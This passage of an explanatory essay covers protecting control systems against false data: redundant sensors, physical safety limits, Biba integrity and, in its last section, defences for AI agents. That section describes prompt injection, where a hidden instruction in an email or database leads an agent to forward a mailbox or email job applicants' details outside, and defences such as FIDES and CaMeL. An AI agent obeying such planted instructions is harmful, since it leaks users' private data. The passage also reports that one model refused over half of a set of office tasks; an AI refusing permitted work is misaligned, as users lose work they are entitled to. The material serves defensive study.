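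These limits apply to unsigned messages, which a traitor can misreport. If each general signs his orders and nobody can forge a signature, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. Lieutenant 2 could no longer invent a "retreat" order, and a commander who signed two different orders would expose himself. However, a signature shows only who sent a value and that nobody has changed it since, so a spoofed GPS receiver could still sign its false position.

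### When the state changes over time

The sensors in a real plant rarely all measure the same thing. One may measure position and another speed, and both quantities keep changing. Control theorists handle this with a model of the plant, which lets them compare readings of different kinds taken at different times. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, use the standard form, which looks like this once the known control inputs are left out:

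x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t) + a(t)

The state x lists the numbers that describe the plant, such as its position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The term w is random noise in the plant, and v is random noise in the sensors. The attack a can take any value at k of the sensors and is zero at the rest. The attacker knows the model and has unlimited computing power, but cannot predict future noise. The operator does not know which k sensors are under attack, but the set stays the same over time.

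A state is observable if the readings over several steps determine it uniquely. For a cart rolling at constant speed, a position sensor is enough because the change between two readings gives the speed, but a speed sensor alone leaves the starting position unknown. A system is k-sparse observable if its state remains observable after any k sensors are removed.

Without noise, an operator can recover the exact state despite k attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable, meaning that the state can still be determined after any 2k sensors are removed. The condition is necessary because, if it fails, some 2k sensors can be removed so that two different states both fit the remaining readings. If k of the removed sensors give readings that fit one state and the other k give readings that fit the other, either group could be the one under attack, and the operator cannot determine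 which state is the true one.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states each explain the readings from all but k of the p sensors. Then at least p − 2k sensors fit both states. Those sensors are enough to determine the state uniquely, so the two states must be the same. Mishra and colleagues point out the parallel with error-correcting codes, in which any two valid messages must differ in at least 2k + 1 places for the receiver to correct k errors.

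Whether a system can tolerate an attack depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. A cart with two position sensors and ten speed sensors cannot tolerate an attack on one sensor, because the attacker can shift one position reading by five metres and none of the speed readings can show which position is right. A cart with only three position sensors can. When every sensor measures the same single quantity, the condition for tolerating k attacked sensors reduces to having 2k + 1 sensors, as for the median.

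*Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) shows that a weaker condition is enough if the operator only wants the error to stay finite. The sensors left after removing any 2k may fail to reveal part of the state, as long as that part settles down by itself. For example, an error in the estimated starting temperature of a cooling component fades as the component cools. A plant with many self-correcting quantities therefore needs fewer sensors. If a system doesn't meet this weaker condition, no estimator can guarantee a finite error.

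### Noise and the cost of searching

Noise makes false readings harder to identify. If one of three noiseless sensors is under attack, the other two still match exactly. With noise, even genuine sensors disagree slightly, so a small attack can look like noise.

Mishra and colleagues deal with this by testing groups of sensors over a long period. For every group of p − k sensors, they run a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's predictions with noisy readings. They calculate the residuals, the differences between the readings and the filter's predictions, and accept a group whose residuals are no larger than noise alone would explain.

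An accepted group may still contain an attacked sensor, but this does little harm. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) works through the simple case where the state is a single number. With at least 2k + 1 sensors, every group of p − k contains at least one genuine sensor. If the estimate were far from the truth for long, that sensor's residuals would be too large and the group would fail the test. An attacker can pass the test only by keeping the average error small.

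Over a long enough period, the average squared error is very probably no worse than it would be for an operator who knew which k sensors were under attack, ignored them, and was left with the least informative sensors. No method can guarantee a better result, because an attacker can make the k sensors output zeros, which carry no information. But an average can hide a short, large error. Over 10,000 steps, an error of 10 units lasting one step adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. This guarantee therefore suits a slow process better than a plant that a brief error could wreck.

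The search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups grows very quickly. Five sensors with two under attack give 10 groups, twenty with six give 38,760, and forty with twelve give about 5.6 billion. Mishra and colleagues reduce the search with solvers that rule out many combinations at once. That helps in practice, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

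### A claim to work with most sensors under attack

The 2k condition implies that no estimator can guarantee the exact state once half the sensors are under attack. In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) calls this condition too conservative and claims that the state is recoverable even beyond that point. If s sensors are under attack, Liu requires only that the state remain observable after the removal of any s sensors, rather than any 2s.

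Liu's method goes through every possible set of s attacked sensors, leaves that set out and calculates the state from the rest. One of these guesses must be right, so the resulting list always contains the true state, but it does not show which entry that is. In one of Liu's examples, two of three sensors are under attack and the list contains the true state, (1, 2), along with (4, 2) and (3, 2). Liu concedes that nobody can identify the true state if it appears only once.

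Liu calculates the state from smaller groups of sensors so that the correct state appears more than once. Every group containing only genuine sensors gives the same answer, so the operator looks for the answer that repeats. This is certain to work if such groups make up more than half of all groups. However, their share can never be larger than the share of genuine sensors, so the method is guaranteed to work only when fewer than half the sensors are under attack, as the older limit requires.

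Liu's main example, with four of six sensors under attack, falls outside this guarantee. The method calculates the state from each sensor alone. The two genuine sensors yield the same state and the four attacked ones yield four different states, so the match identifies the true state. This works only because the false signals are unrelated. If all four had fitted the same false state, the operator would have found four matching results for it and two for the true one.

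Liu argues that such coordination is very hard, because the attacker would need exact knowledge of the system and would have to change the right readings at every step. But under the usual threat model, the attacker has these abilities. Liu's second method checks whether each candidate state follows the plant's equations from step to step, but a false state that follows them also passes. Neither method allows for noise, which would prevent even genuine sensors from matching exactly.

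The 2025 result therefore does not contradict the older limit, which covers every attack by k sensors. Liu's methods go beyond that limit only when the false signals are inconsistent with one another. These methods could still be useful against faults, since sensors that break independently will seldom indicate the same wrong state.

### A guaranteed region instead of a single estimate

When most of the sensors may be false, an estimator can still give a guarantee if it returns a region instead of a point. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works even if all sensors but one are under attack. It requires a cap on the number of attacked sensors, known limits on the noise and a starting region that contains the true state. The remaining genuine sensors must also be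 enough to observe the state.

At each step, the method uses the model to calculate every state the plant could have reached. For each sensor, it keeps the states that fit the reading, allowing for noise. It then forms groups of sensors small enough that at least one group must be entirely genuine, and for each group it finds the states that fit all the readings. The final set combines the states found for all the groups, so it must include the true state.

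In one example, the model limits the state to between −20 and 20, each sensor is accurate to within 0.1, and the true value is 4. With one of three sensors under attack, only the two genuine ones agree, and the region runs from 3.88 to 4.03. With two under attack, the region splits into two parts, from −6.12 to −5.9 and from 3.83 to 4.03, and the method cannot determine which contains the true value. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong part, because the two false sensors agree with each other.

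The two-part answer may be all an operator needs. If the plant is dangerous only above 10, both parts are safe, so it doesn't matter which is right. If the plant is dangerous below −5, the operator must act as if it may already be in danger. An attacker can therefore cause false alarms but, as long as the assumptions hold, cannot hide a real danger.

Niazi and colleagues also claim that there is a limit to how much an attacker can degrade the accuracy, because the method discards readings inconsistent with the model. This seems too strong for an unstable plant with most of its sensors under attack. If the model doubles any difference between two states at each step, a false state that starts 1 unit from the truth can be 1,024 units away after ten steps while remaining consistent with the model. The region would still contain the true state but be too wide to be useful. In the worst case,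 the number of separate parts can also grow exponentially over time, and merging them to save computation reduces accuracy somewhat.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees hold only if the number of false sensors stays within a cap. Ren and colleagues say designers can base the cap on what they know about each sensor's quality, or treat it as the level of resilience they are willing to pay for. A designer can buy more sensors, but an attacker may still corrupt more of them than the cap allows. An attacker who replaces all the satellite signals at a GPS receiver exceeds any cap on false satellites, so the cap is believable only if one cause cannot corrupt many sensors at once.

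For most estimators, the cap also applies to the whole period of observation. Ren and colleagues warn that their own method and the earlier ones they review can fail completely if the attacker moves from sensor to sensor. An attacker who corrupts two of five sensors in the morning and two others in the afternoon never corrupts more than two at a time, but only one sensor stays uncorrupted all day. The set-based method allows such changes because it applies the cap at each step.

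The median needs no model of the plant, but the estimators for changing states do. Suppose a tank drains at 10 litres a minute in the model, but a worn valve actually lets out 12. After an hour, a correct reading from the level sensor will be 120 litres below a prediction based on the model alone, and the estimator may reject it as false. Allowing larger differences would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without having them rejected.

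Estimating a changing state also takes time. Without noise, it takes at most as many steps as there are quantities in the state, but noise can make it take far more. If a sensor's random error is typically 1 unit, an operator needs about 900 readings to tell a steady shift of 0.1 from chance with reasonable confidence. At one reading a second, that takes 15 minutes, and the plant has to withstand whatever the attacker does in the meantime.

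## The case for limiting harm without relying on the data

A plant needs other protection while an estimator works out which sensor is false, and some security engineers think this protection matters more than the estimator. They assume that an attacker will eventually control the data, and they ask how much damage the equipment could then do. To limit that damage, they recommend an independent safety layer that does not use the data or software it protects against. In a relief valve, for example, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes it open, so a false pressure reading cannot keep it closed.

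### Working backwards from the damage

Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, developed a detailed version of this approach called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The laboratory assumes that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" penetrate any network they target. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) also assume the attacker has every password, physical access, expert knowledge of the equipment and ample money. They focus on how bad an attack would be rather than how likely it is.

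The method has four phases:

1. The team names the outcomes that the organisation could not accept and gives each a threshold, such as a power cut that costs more than a million dollars to repair.
2. It maps the systems that could produce each outcome and marks every place where one system trusts another without checking.
3. It plans the attack as an adversary would, listing what the attacker would have to know, reach and change.
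4. It looks for an engineering change that makes the outcome impossible to cause by digital means.

Freeman and colleagues call such a change a protection. They use mitigations, which only help to detect, disrupt or recover from an attack, when a protection is impossible or undesirable.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty of mapping dependencies, where a missing link can invalidate a calculated bound. False data could cause a tank to overfill through thousands of routes in the software, but if a single pump fills the tank, every route has to go through that pump. A device that cuts the pump's power therefore blocks all of them, including any that nobody listed. The engineer still needs a complete list of the ways liquid can enter the tank, but that list is short, and someone can check it by following the pipes.

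Several kinds of device can limit harm without relying on the data. Reisinger (2022), in *Die Grenzen der Digitalisierung*, lists relief valves, rupture discs and mechanical governors, which hold an engine below a set speed. A narrow pipe limits how fast a tank can fill. A one-way link is hardware that carries data out of a plant but not into it. It blocks commands from outside but does not stop false readings that start inside.

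A limit stored as a software setting is much weaker. Many motors vibrate dangerously at certain speeds, so their electronic drives store a list of speeds to skip. Freeman and colleagues cite the researcher Reid Wightman, who found that this setting could be overwritten in many cases.

The Department of Energy has a national strategy for the broader practice, cyber-informed engineering, which aims to remove such weaknesses early in design. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* describes Idaho National Laboratory's method as the first practical form of cyber-informed engineering. According to the laboratory, ordinary hazard analysis often misses digital attacks because engineers developed it for physical and operational risks.

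### A tank with a false level reading

Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank protected by a float switch. A programmable controller runs the pump that fills the tank, and the separate float switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply if the liquid rises too high. Since 27 July 2026, hackers have been targeting two models of controller that US water utilities use, according to FDD's *Insurers Should Require a Cyber Safety Standard of Care* (2026).

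Freeman and colleagues give no numbers, but a simple example shows what the switch achieves. Suppose the tank is 5 metres high with a floor area of 20 square metres. The pump delivers 1 cubic metre a minute, which raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute. The controller should stop the pump at 4 metres, but an attacker freezes the level reading at 3 metres, so the controller keeps the pump running.

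The float switch sits at 4.5 metres and is accurate to within 5 centimetres. The pump takes up to half a minute to stop delivering liquid after the switch acts. The highest possible level is then

h + e + (q/A) × t = 4.5 + 0.05 + (1/20) × 0.5 = 4.575 metres

where h is the height of the switch, e its error, q the fill rate, A the floor area and t the stopping time. If nobody draws liquid from the tank in the meantime, the levels are as follows.

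| Minutes after the pump should have stopped | Without a float switch | With a float switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 10 | 4.50 m | 4.50 m |
| 20 | 5.00 m, overflow begins | at most 4.58 m |
| 60 | 5.00 m, 40 cubic metres spilled | at most 4.58 m |

The formula does not include the false reading, so the highest level is the same whether the reading is wrong by a centimetre or a kilometre, and however many other systems have acted on it.

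The fill rate used to calculate the limit has to be the most the pump can physically deliver. If the controller normally runs the pump at half speed, an attacker can double the flow to 2 cubic metres a minute, which raises the limit to 4.6 metres. The limit also fails if liquid can enter by another route, such as a second pump on a different power supply or a pipe that fills the tank by gravity.

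The switch prevents only the outcome the engineer chose to guard against. A falsely high reading would make the controller stop filling too early, and the tank could run dry. Preventing that would take another device, such as a low-level switch that shuts off the outflow. The switch also protects only against digital attacks, since someone at the tank could jam the float.

### When the float switch fails as well

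The fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005 began with almost exactly this arrangement. A tank's automatic gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, so the displayed level stopped changing. The tank's independent high-level switch also failed, and petrol spilled from vents in the roof. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024) reports that the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and injured over 40 people. It attributes the false sense of security to how the switch was designed, installed and maintained.

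Buncefield shows that a physical device provides a firm limit only if someone makes sure it works. A float switch may not be needed for years, and until then a broken one looks the same as a working one. If a switch fails on average once in 50 years and a technician tests it every year, it will be broken about 1% of the time. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it is broken at the end of that period is about 18%. Both failures at Buncefield were faults, so the case isn't evidence that an attacker could defeat such a switch through the data.

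An attacker who falsifies the level of one tank can choose when to do it, but normally can't pick a tank with a broken switch without access to the maintenance records. Random failure rates are therefore more meaningful for the switch than for a sensor under attack. However, an attacker who can falsify the levels of many tanks doesn't need to know which switches are broken. If 100 tanks have switches that are each broken 1% of the time, independently of one another, falsifying all 100 levels has a 63% chance of making at least one tank overflow.

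Operators can also undo the separation unintentionally. *Restoring Trust*, a chapter on cyber-informed engineering, lists ordinary operating needs that erode it. Vendors want remote access for diagnosis, technicians carry updates on removable drives, and designers put control and safety systems on a common data bus. The chapter includes the common bus among the things that undermine an air gap, which is the complete separation of a system from other networks. If the float switch reported to the controller over a shared bus instead of cutting the power directly, the attacker could falsify its signal too.

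### Depending on less

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applies similar reasoning to systems that national security depends on. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) argues that the features that make digital systems useful also make them vulnerable. Connections that let people collaborate also let intruders in, and complexity adds flaws as well as capabilities. Danzig therefore wants the government to give up some of these benefits in its most important systems.

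The report's summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, proposes reducing what systems can do, building people and non-digital components into them, adding digital alternatives of different design, and paying for systems that degrade gradually. In a lecture described in NYU's *Richard Danzig of the Rand Corp. Delivers the Fifth Sloan Foundation Lecture*, Danzig gives the memory in office printers as an example of needless capability. Removing functions also makes the remaining system easier to analyse, because dropping a single on/off decision halves the number of joint outcomes.

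Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, accepts in *A Rubicon* (2018) that spare components stop cascades that begin with random faults. But he argues that redundancy "adds to risk rather than subtracting from it" against a deliberate attacker, because every copy has the same weakness. He wants alternative mechanisms that cannot fail in the same way, which he compares to the cleared ground that stops a forest fire.

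Geer's claim is too strong as a general rule. The median of five thermometers tolerates two false readings. If all five share a flaw that lets an attacker falsify every one, the median is no better than a single thermometer, but it isn't usually worse. Redundancy does add risk where any one component can cause the harm alone, e.g. where each of five controllers can open the same valve. His argument for using different mechanisms still holds. A float switch and an electronic gauge share few weaknesses, so adding the switch is likely to help more than adding a second gauge of the same model.

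Geer also argues that society should keep its manual and mechanical systems while it still has them. They are already paid for, so keeping them is cheap, whereas rebuilding them after they have decayed would be unaffordable. He thinks long quiet periods make this decay more likely, because people take the absence of incidents as proof of safety and come to depend even more on the digital system. He therefore wants the non-digital option in continuous use. A separate problem is whether people can still operate it when they suddenly have to.

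### A simple controller in reserve

Mechanical stops suit equipment with a fixed danger point, such as the rim of a tank. For a moving vehicle, the danger point depends on its speed and on what is ahead, so the limit has to be calculated. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a software version of the independent layer, called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A monitor lets the complex controller run while the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe, and switches to the simple one before it is too late to do so. Simplex belongs to a wider family of designs, called runtime assurance, in which a monitor can override an unverified controller while the system runs.

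Consider a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second towards a wall. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. The monitor must therefore leave room for 0.1 seconds of acceleration followed by braking:

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² + 20.2²/(2 × 5) ≈ 42.8 metres

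The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check, and the third is the braking distance from its new speed. If the monitor switches control to the brakes whenever the distance to the wall is below 42.8 metres, the vehicle cannot hit the wall, whatever the complex controller does. That controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the engineer has to verify only the monitor, the switch and the brakes.

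The proof holds only if the measured distance is correct. If the rangefinder overstates the distance by 15 metres, the monitor switches when the wall is really 27.8 metres away. The simple controller then works perfectly, but it takes over too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 11 metres a second, or 40 kilometres an hour. Chen and Shin (2026), in *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, place Sha's design among those that improve reliability provided the data can be trusted. Simplex therefore protects against bad software, but it protects against bad data only if the monitor has some other source of information.

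If the engineer knows that the measured distance can be wrong by at most 15 metres, the monitor can switch at 57.8 metres instead. The vehicle is safe again, but it has to keep further away from everything. Without a known maximum error, no threshold is large enough. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps if the attacker cannot reach both sensors, and the monitor can then ignore the main one. The float switch is in effect a Simplex monitor of this kind, with a separate sensor and only one possible action.

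A safety system that acts on false sensor data can also create danger. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS to prevent stalls by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. It had priority over the pilots but relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the pilots had to counteract MCAS to control the aircraft, and two aircraft crashed. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors and activates only once. Chen and Shin object that this gives priority back to the pilots, whose errors MCAS was supposed to correct.

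Attackers can exploit automatic protections in the same way. Freeman and colleagues warn that false data could make a power grid's protective devices operate wrongly, or lead a control room operator to cut off customers to prevent an outage that would not have happened.

### Vehicles that trust no single reading

Chen and Shin propose a different design for cars that either a driver or an automated system can steer. They assume that any data may be false, including readings from the car's own sensors and position reports from other cars. Their software, CADCA, determines whether the car follows the driver's commands or the automated system's when the two conflict.

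CADCA first compares the data in small overlapping groups. For example, it checks whether another car's reported speed matches the change in its reported position, and whether that position matches the distance on radar. A failed check may have several explanations, so CADCA builds a separate picture of the traffic for each of the most likely ones. It then tests both commands against every picture. If neither command looks dangerous in any of them, the driver keeps control. If only one command looks dangerous, CADCA chooses the other. If both do, it picks the one that would take longer to cause a collision in the most likely picture.

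Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases because experiments on a real car would have been too dangerous. When only another car's speed was false, CADCA blocked the unsafe command in at least 92% of cases in every type of scenario, and in over 98% of those where a car ahead braked suddenly. It never blocked a safe command in these tests. A comparison system that combined sensor data more conventionally blocked at most 55% of the unsafe commands.

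A more capable attacker falsifies everything the other car reports, so that its position, speed and heading are consistent with one another. CADCA still succeeded in over 92% of the sudden-braking and side-collision cases. In unsafe lane changes and at intersections, its success rate fell to between 42% and 64%, because the false reports contained no information about how the other car was really moving. This was still more than 40 percentage points better than the comparison system, but it falls far short of a guaranteed limit on harm.

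Chen and Shin also degraded the car's own radar and camera. The success rate in lane changes then ranged from 50% to 94%, but every figure for that scenario is a multiple of one eighteenth. This suggests that each is based on only about 18 cases, too few for the differences between them to mean much.

CADCA needs no trusted sensor, but it needs some of the data to be true. If an attacker falsifies data from several cars so that they all agree, there is no inconsistency to find. Chen and Shin consider such an attack unrealistic because the attacker would need precise control over many sensors at once. They may be right about today's attackers, but CADCA's guarantee, like those for redundant sensors, holds only if there is a limit on what the attacker can falsify.

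A vehicle physically limited to 30 kilometres an hour carries at most 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 50, even if its sensor data is false. The limit increases the time for a 10-kilometre trip at top speed from 12 minutes to 20.

### Where physical limits run out

A relief valve works because the dangerous quantity, pressure, is also what opens the valve. Many harmful decisions involve no quantity that could trigger a safeguard in this way. An ambulance that a dispatch computer sends to the wrong address drives the same way as one sent to the right address. Medical advice based on another patient's test results may be to take an ordinary drug at an ordinary dose. These decisions are harmful because they don't fit the facts, so a safeguard would have to compare them with the facts, which again requires relying on data.

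A limit can sometimes prevent part of the harm. In many traffic signals, separate hardware keeps false traffic data from causing a collision by giving crossing streets a green light at the same time, but it does not stop a routing system from sending thousands of cars into the same jam. A maximum dose on an infusion pump prevents a massive overdose, but a lower dose can still be wrong for a particular patient.

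Where limits are possible, they can make normal operation much less efficient. Fitting the tank with a narrower pipe that admits a quarter of the flow would give an operator 80 minutes instead of 20 to notice a false reading before the tank overflowed. But filling the empty tank to its normal level would then take more than five hours each time, instead of 80 minutes. Danzig accepts such losses, and FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014) quotes his call to "forsake some efficiencies, speed or capabilities". Geer considers inefficiency a small sacrifice for robustness. That is fair for a float switch, which barely affects normal operation, but less convincing for a limit that slows work every day to prevent a rare attack. Danzig himself expects users to buy less security than they could, because of its cost and inconvenience.

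Stopping can be dangerous too. If the tank supplies cooling water to a furnace that uses half a cubic metre a minute, the 90 cubic metres left when the float switch cuts the pump to prevent an overflow will last three hours. The furnace will then overheat unless someone has restarted the pump. Freeman and colleagues warn that any design change can introduce new risks, and they recommend a thorough review of its costs and benefits first.

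The danger grows when many devices stop together. If the 10,000 home batteries in the earlier example were all supplying full power, and each disconnected itself whenever a reading looked wrong, one false signal could remove 10 megawatts from the grid at once. Spreading the disconnections over ten minutes would slow the loss to 1 megawatt a minute, but the last batteries would keep acting on the false signal for ten minutes.

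## The case for requiring integrity or not building

Redundancy fails once an attacker controls more sensors than the design allows for, and physical limits can't catch a decision that is harmful only because it doesn't match actual conditions. When neither safeguard is enough and nobody can ensure the data's integrity, some engineers and social scientists conclude that people shouldn't build the system, or at least shouldn't connect it to others. The most recent version of this argument concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one.

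### Observations that an adversary supplies

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) applies a model of fighter pilots' decisions to AI agents. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described those decisions as a repeating loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The pilot who went through the loop faster had the advantage. An AI agent runs the same loop, but it observes web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, so an attacker can supply the observations and doesn't need to be faster than the agent.

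The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to an outside address. The language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, with nothing to mark which part has authority. Raghavan and Schneier suspect that the problem can't be solved in present models, because the attack exploits the same ability to follow ordinary language that makes the models useful.

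They add that a faster loop leaves less time to verify anything, and that damage persists in the agent's memory. If the agent summarises a conversation that contains a hidden instruction, the summary may contain it too, but wiping the memory also erases legitimate context. Airliners have a similar problem when their receivers store false satellite orbits.

Raghavan and Schneier therefore ask "whether the architecture permits integrity at all", on the premise that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". That premise is false in general. A reader who commented on the blog version of *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* objected that hospitals and shops are more reliable than the people in them, and the median of five thermometers is likewise more reliable than a single thermometer. The premise is much stronger for an agent whose sources all come from one attacker, because there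 are no genuine readings to outnumber the false ones.

### Fast, smart and secure

Raghavan and Schneier describe a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent is slow because it checks everything, and the two authors think AI itself can't do the checking. A secure and fast agent must have limited abilities, like the tank's float switch.

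This rule has exceptions. A chess program is fast and plays extremely well, and if it gets the board position from a trusted source, nobody can mislead it with a false one. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A program that assigns 500 trains to platforms may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but a short conventional program can instantly confirm that no two trains share a platform at the same time.

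The trilemma is more convincing when an agent must read what strangers write and the right action depends on what they wrote. If a route planner reads on a web page that a bridge is closed, it can quickly check who published the page, but checking whether the bridge is closed requires another source and takes time. An agent may therefore be secure against hidden instructions but not against a false report about the bridge.

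### Biba's rule

The formal version of the demand for integrity dates from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by the computer scientist Ken Biba for the US Air Force. It starts from a gap in military security rules, which controlled who could read information but barely covered who could change it. For example, a database of transport routes can't be secret because many people need to read it, but sabotaging it could wreck military logistics in an emergency.

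Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may change only data at its own level or below. If a program s reads an item o₁ and writes an item o₂, their levels must satisfy

i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁)

The output can't have a higher level than the input. The same limit applies to the next program that reads o₂, so information can't rise in level, however long the chain is.

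Biba's low-water mark policy permits the forbidden reading but makes the program pay for it. After reading an item o, the program's level becomes

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

Suppose a rain gauge on a hillside sends its readings over an open radio link. Anyone nearby could falsify them, so the gauge gets level 1, the lowest of three. Four systems depend on the gauge, the first directly and each of the others through the one before it.

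| System | What it reads | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecast | The rain gauge and several river gauges | 3 | 1 |
| Dam gate controller | The flood forecast | 3 | 1 |
| Power station scheduler | The planned releases from the dam | 2 | 1 |
| Road barriers | The power station's planned outflow | 3 | 1 |

Three of the four systems receive nothing directly from the gauge, but all four drop to its level. If the dam's gates have level 3, the controller may no longer move them. The rule has kept a false rain reading from opening the dam, but it has done so by disabling the automatic controller.

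MITRE's report acknowledges that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". Reading one low-integrity item can lock a program out of things it needs until it is restarted. In a variant that lowers the level of data as well as programs, careless reading eventually lowers everything to the bottom level. Under the strict policy, the forecast can't read the rain gauge, so all four systems keep their levels but the forecast has no rainfall data. According to Young's university lecture *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict policy had much lasting influence.

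The designer could also cut one link by having the road barriers take their reading from a trusted water-level gauge beside the road. The barriers would then stay at level 3 whatever happened upstream, but they would close later than barriers that receive advance notice of a release.

Giving an output the lowest integrity level among its inputs ignores how many good sources there are. Nine trusted rain gauges don't raise the level of a forecast that also reads one bad gauge. The median of five thermometers, two of them false, would also get the lowest level, although its error has a proven limit. Biba's third option, the ring policy, can allow such methods because it lets a program read anything if someone has verified that the program checks what it reads. Taking a median could count as such a check if the designer can justify the assumed limit on the number of false sensors. Requiring integrity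 therefore doesn't have to exclude redundancy, but the designer must explain why the combined reading deserves more trust than the worst sensor.

Biba's model also does not address whether data are true. Biba says a system has integrity if it keeps to a defined code of behaviour, and people outside the system assign the integrity levels. If leaves block a rain gauge rated level 3, the highest level, its false report of no rain passes down the chain with that rating.

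### Tracking where an agent's data came from

Several new designs apply Biba's idea to AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which labels everything an agent reads. Once untrusted text has entered the language model's context, FIDES blocks consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address.

On its own, this would disable an agent as quickly as the rain gauge disabled the dam. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, and the main model receives only the variables' names. When the task requires information from a variable, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.

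How well this works depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. Forwarding a report to a manager is an example, since the agent doesn't need to read the report. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the list determines the actions. In their tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent with one model and 16% more with a stronger one.

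CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates instructions from data more firmly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted material and fills in values that the program needs, such as an email address.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
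4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those records against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

In CaMeL, a hidden instruction can change the email address but can't add a step to the program. Raghavan and Schneier dismiss using separate models because, they say, it doubles what an attacker can target. That objection seems too quick when applied to CaMeL, because the interpreter enforces the separation and neither model has to recognise an attack.

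The protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details elsewhere. The agent that read the database ignored it, and so did the coordinating agent. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

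Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, as long as one agent's request can include what another found. Their remedy sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned, and the data stay labelled with their origin. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately and 0% with the new scheme. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that as immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model.

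The protection lowers the share of harmless tasks that the agents complete.

| Model | Industrial tasks, unprotected | Industrial tasks, protected | Office and travel tasks, unprotected | Office and travel tasks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 68% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 80% | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 48% | 78% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 51% | 76% | 27% |
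| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64% | 27% | 28% | 7% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better, and the table broadly supports them. But the two strongest models did worse on different kinds of task. GPT-5.5 lost 8 points on the industrial tasks and 21 on the office tasks, while Fable 5 lost 20 and 7. The margins of error are wide, because each set has only about a hundred tasks and Fable 5's office figures cover just 45 of 97, leaving out the 52 it refused to attempt. Still, the size of the loss seems to depend at least as much on the work as on the model.

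Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before anyone had seen the data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. In some industrial tasks, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent above it continued without detecting the substitution.

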